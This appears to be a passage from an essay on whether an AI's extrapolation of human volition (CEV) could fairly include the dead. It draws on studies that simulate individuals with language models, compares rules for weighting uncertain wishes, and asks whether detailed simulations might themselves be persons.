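Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to simulate particular people in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to answer survey questions as that person would. The simulations matched about 69% of the participants' answers to the General Social Survey. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 81% of the time, so the simulations were about 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. Simulations that used only details such as age, sex and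 race were about 71% as accurate by the same measure.

Jefferson's letters might partly substitute for an interview, though nobody asked him a standard list of questions. The woman in the parish register is closer to the participants for whom the model had only demographic details. Even that comparison makes the AI's task look easier than it is, because the model had been trained on a great deal of writing by and about modern Americans.

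A later test, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared simulations with the people they represented in 19 studies. On average, the simulations' answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the people's answers, and they varied less. The simulations worked better for participants with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. If this pattern also held for people in the past, the errors would be greatest for those who left the fewest records.

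All these studies try to match people as they are, including the mistakes that CEV would correct. A simulation might correctly predict that a man wants to cut foreign aid without showing whether he would still want to once he learned how little his country spends on it. A closer test would be to interview people, let them spend a weekend hearing evidence and arguing about a question, and see whether a model based on the interviews predicted their final views. Even a successful test would cover only a weekend's reflection.

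### Whether a rough model of a population is enough

Yudkowsky thought CEV might not need accurate models of individuals. Predictions about a population can be more reliable than predictions about any one member, because individual errors partly cancel out. In his example, an AI is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something on reflection, without being able to identify them. If CEV only had to provide "emergency first aid" to civilisation, he thought even very crude models based on very little information might get some things right.

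He was discussing people alive today. Errors cancel only if they point in different directions, and an AI that misunderstands one medieval peasant because landowners wrote most of the sources will probably misunderstand millions of others in the same way. A crude model could still be right that they didn't want their children to starve, but it would be less useful for judging whether they wanted the forest to outlast their religion.

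An AI that relies on a crude model may also be consulting only the type of person the villager was, not the villager herself. Suppose it knows only her sex, village and approximate dates, and estimates that 70% of such women wanted to keep the forest. The estimate would be the same if she had secretly hated the forest, because none of the evidence depends on her wishes.

Defenders of the method could compare it to an opinion poll, which we accept as a measure of public opinion even though it leaves most people out. But a good poll gives everyone a chance of selection, whereas the villager had almost no chance of leaving a record of her views. Yudkowsky wrote that he would like his own details and choices to affect the result because this would give him a sense of taking part, though he guessed that CEV could work without it. Someone who thinks fairness requires consulting each person should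 find a crude model of the dead less satisfactory than Yudkowsky does.

### Teaching a medieval villager modern science

Even if the AI knew all of the villager's opinions, it would still have to work out how they would develop. One of Yudkowsky's conditions is that people "had grown up farther together". He included it because people form their views in company, and a model of someone thinking alone in a padded cell would omit the influences that make people kinder. For the living, the AI can start from existing relationships and estimate how they would continue. The villager and Jefferson have no relationship to continue, because she died almost four centuries before he was born. Designers would have to invent the circumstances of their meeting, including the language they spoke and what each had learned beforehand.

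Those choices could affect what she ended up wanting, even if she eventually learned the same facts either way. Suppose she wanted to keep the forest because she believed a spirit lived there. If her first teacher convinces her that there is no spirit, she may lose interest in the trees before she learns anything else about them. If a forester who loves old oaks teaches her first, he might give her new reasons to care before she loses the original one.

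Correcting an outlook also differs from replacing it. If the villager learns that felling trees doesn't cause disease, she gives up one belief and keeps the rest. A full education in modern science would change much more, because her ideas about illness, weather, justice and the duties of lords and peasants might all depend on the belief that God arranged the world for a purpose. Someone who no longer believed this might have little in common with the villager except her memories. Yudkowsky raises the same doubt about his hunter-gatherer, Fred, and asks whether today's Fred would recognise the future Freds who had rejected so many of their people's beliefs.

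But a wish can outlast the belief that first came with it. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve. He claims that Steve is dangerous, but his real reason is hatred. Fred also hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He later learns that such beings are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred grows stronger, and he would be horrified to remember that he had wanted to kill Steve. The villager's reverence for the forest might similarly survive the loss of her religion, but an AI would need to know a lot about her to tell.

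Yudkowsky distinguishes three degrees of distance between a person and their extrapolated volition. Applied to the villager, they might look like this:

| Distance | How she would react | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short | She would readily agree once someone explained it | She stops fearing that felling trees will cause disease |
| Medium | She would agree only after long education and argument, and it would then seem obvious | She decides that people of every religion deserve equal rights |
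| Long | She would find it incomprehensible | She takes a view on how copies of a digital mind should vote |

Designers could let the AI make only small changes when it extrapolates the values of the dead. It would then be less likely to replace a dead person's values with somebody else's, but it would also leave many old prejudices in place. Defenders of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) rely on larger changes when they argue that past support for slavery would disappear.

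We know what the villager's descendants came to believe, and might use that to infer the villager's own volition. Qiu and colleagues tested a related idea, using some methods that extend past changes in values into the future. They score a century's answer to a question as −1 if that century's model prefers one option and 1 if it prefers the other. If the score rises from −1 to 1 from one century to the next, a straight line gives 3 for the century after, meaning a stronger preference for the second option. In their test of prediction, such methods did no better than following each century's current answers. The highest scores were 31.3 and 31.7 out of a possible 45. Qiu and colleagues regard these results as exploratory.

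This kind of trend is a change in a society's views, which can happen without anyone changing their mind, because people with old views die and people with new ones are born. The villager might have kept her views through any amount of argument. Also, "not every change is an improvement," as Arbital puts it. The forest's religion might have died out because its followers reconsidered it, or because a conqueror banned it. Qiu and colleagues say that they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but their test rewards an AI for being close to the views of later centuries.

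A good reply to some of these worries is that extrapolation would drastically change living people too, since on Arbital's account they would know everything the AI knew. The gap between a medieval peasant and a modern engineer may be small compared with the gap between that engineer and someone who knows everything a superintelligence knows. If such a large change replaces a person with someone else, CEV has this problem for the living as well as the dead.

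A commenter on the Arbital page suggests giving anyone's improved self only the knowledge and skills that the person could have gained with enough time and resources. This is a reply to the philosopher David Sobel's objection that a perfected version of someone might find their ordinary life so inferior that it would recommend death. With the limit, the improved self would see its original as misinformed but not hopeless. For the villager, though, "enough time and resources" would have to include almost seven centuries of other people's discoveries, so the limit might not restrict much.

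### When a simulation might be a person

An AI might try to overcome its ignorance by simulating the villager in great detail. Readers often asked Yudkowsky what would happen if an AI couldn't model people without creating simulations that were themselves people. He replied that he can imagine other people, at least roughly, without creating new ones in his head. But he did not claim to have solved the problem. He accepted that a ban on conscious simulations might limit how accurately an AI could predict individuals, and he worried that it could also bias the results or prevent the AI from extrapolating people's views on some questions, such as which simulations are conscious.

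The problem is worse for the dead. An AI might one day be able to scan a living person's brain, so that adding detail to a simulation would also make it more accurate. It could not scan the villager's brain, so it would have to make up most of the details, and it could construct a million different women who all fitted the surviving evidence. Each of them might be conscious, but at most a few would closely resemble the real villager, and nobody could tell which ones.

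Suppose one simulation did match her, unlikely as that is. Some people would say the villager was alive again. The AI could then ask her what she wanted, and she would have as good a claim to a place in the base as a revived cryonics patient. Others would say the AI had created a new person with the villager's memories. This person's opinions would be good evidence of what the villager thought, but she would also have wishes and a claim of her own. On either view, switching her off afterwards might be killing her. An AI that tried to consult every dead person this way could create billions of people who needed somewhere to live.

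### How to check the answer

A living person can object to an AI's account of what she wants. Yudkowsky thinks that when one person is helping another, the person being helped should have the final say if she has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at extrapolating what others want and too ready to interfere for each other's good. Evidence from medicine supports his caution. In a 2006 review of 16 studies, David Shalowitz and colleagues found that people acting for patients, usually close relatives, correctly predicted which treatments the patients would want only 68% of the time.

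Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same rule to CEV, because he thinks it would be silly to argue with one's own extrapolated volition. But living people could complain to the designers before the system started, and the designers could switch it off or look for the mistake. Neither the villager nor anyone who knew her can complain.

An objection doesn't prove that the extrapolation is wrong, though. Arbital imagines that the ancient Greeks build a CEV system, look at the result before running it, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. The system might still have extrapolated their volition correctly. If the villager could see her own extrapolated volition, she might be just as horrified, and the designers would still have to work out whether the extrapolation was wrong. Without her, they lose only a warning that something might be wrong.

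An AI could test its predictions about well-documented people by setting aside some of the evidence. It could build a model of Jefferson from what he wrote before September 1789, then check whether the model predicted his letter to Madison about the rights of the living. The same method could test predictions about how people change. John Newton commanded slave ships in the early 1750s, became a clergyman and published a pamphlet against the slave trade in 1788. Researchers could give a model his early journals and letters and ask it what he would eventually think of the trade.

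Most language models have been trained on text about Newton, so the test would need one trained only on text from before he changed his mind. That would be difficult, because even TypewriterLM's collection has relatively little text from before 1800. A correct prediction also wouldn't show that the AI understood how reflection changes people's minds, since company and circumstances change them too. A method that passed these tests might still fail for people like the villager, who left no writing that could be withheld from the model and used to check its predictions.

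### Wide error bounds

Someone who wants to include the dead can accept that all these difficulties make the villager's volition hard to measure and still hold that it counts. A country doesn't strike people off the electoral roll because pollsters can't reach them. On this view, the AI should include the villager and account for how uncertain it is about what the villager would want. Yudkowsky already wanted CEV to allow for uncertainty about the living instead of guessing.

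This is a good reply to anyone who would exclude the dead only because their wishes are uncertain. But the AI would still need a rule for how much influence to give uncertain wishes, and that rule could decide the result. Suppose 1,000 people once lived near the forest. Of the 100 who left writings, 70 wanted to clear it and 30 wanted to keep it. For each of the other 900, the AI estimates a 55% chance that they wanted to keep it.

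| How the AI treats the 900 | Weight for keeping | Weight for clearing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 30 | 70 | Clear |
| Counts them fully, divided according to the estimate | 525 | 475 | Keep |
| Counts each as one-twentieth of a person because it is unsure | 54.75 | 90.25 | Clear |
| Allows for every possibility | 30 to 930 | 70 to 970 | Undecided |

Reducing people's influence when the AI is unsure about them gives the 100 writers 69% of the weight in the third row, even though the rule seems cautious. The AI would be guided mainly by the people already best represented in the historical record. The second rule avoids this by counting everyone equally, but it relies heavily on the estimate. If the true figure were 45%, the forest's supporters would lose 435 to 565.

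The last rule best reflects the limits of the evidence. It would give the dead influence mainly where the range is narrow, as it probably is on whether children should starve, and the living would usually agree with them there anyway. It gives no answer about the forest. When living people's wishes are this uncertain, Yudkowsky wants CEV to leave their options open until they decide. The villager will never decide, so the AI would have to keep the forest standing indefinitely or leave the choice to people who are still alive.
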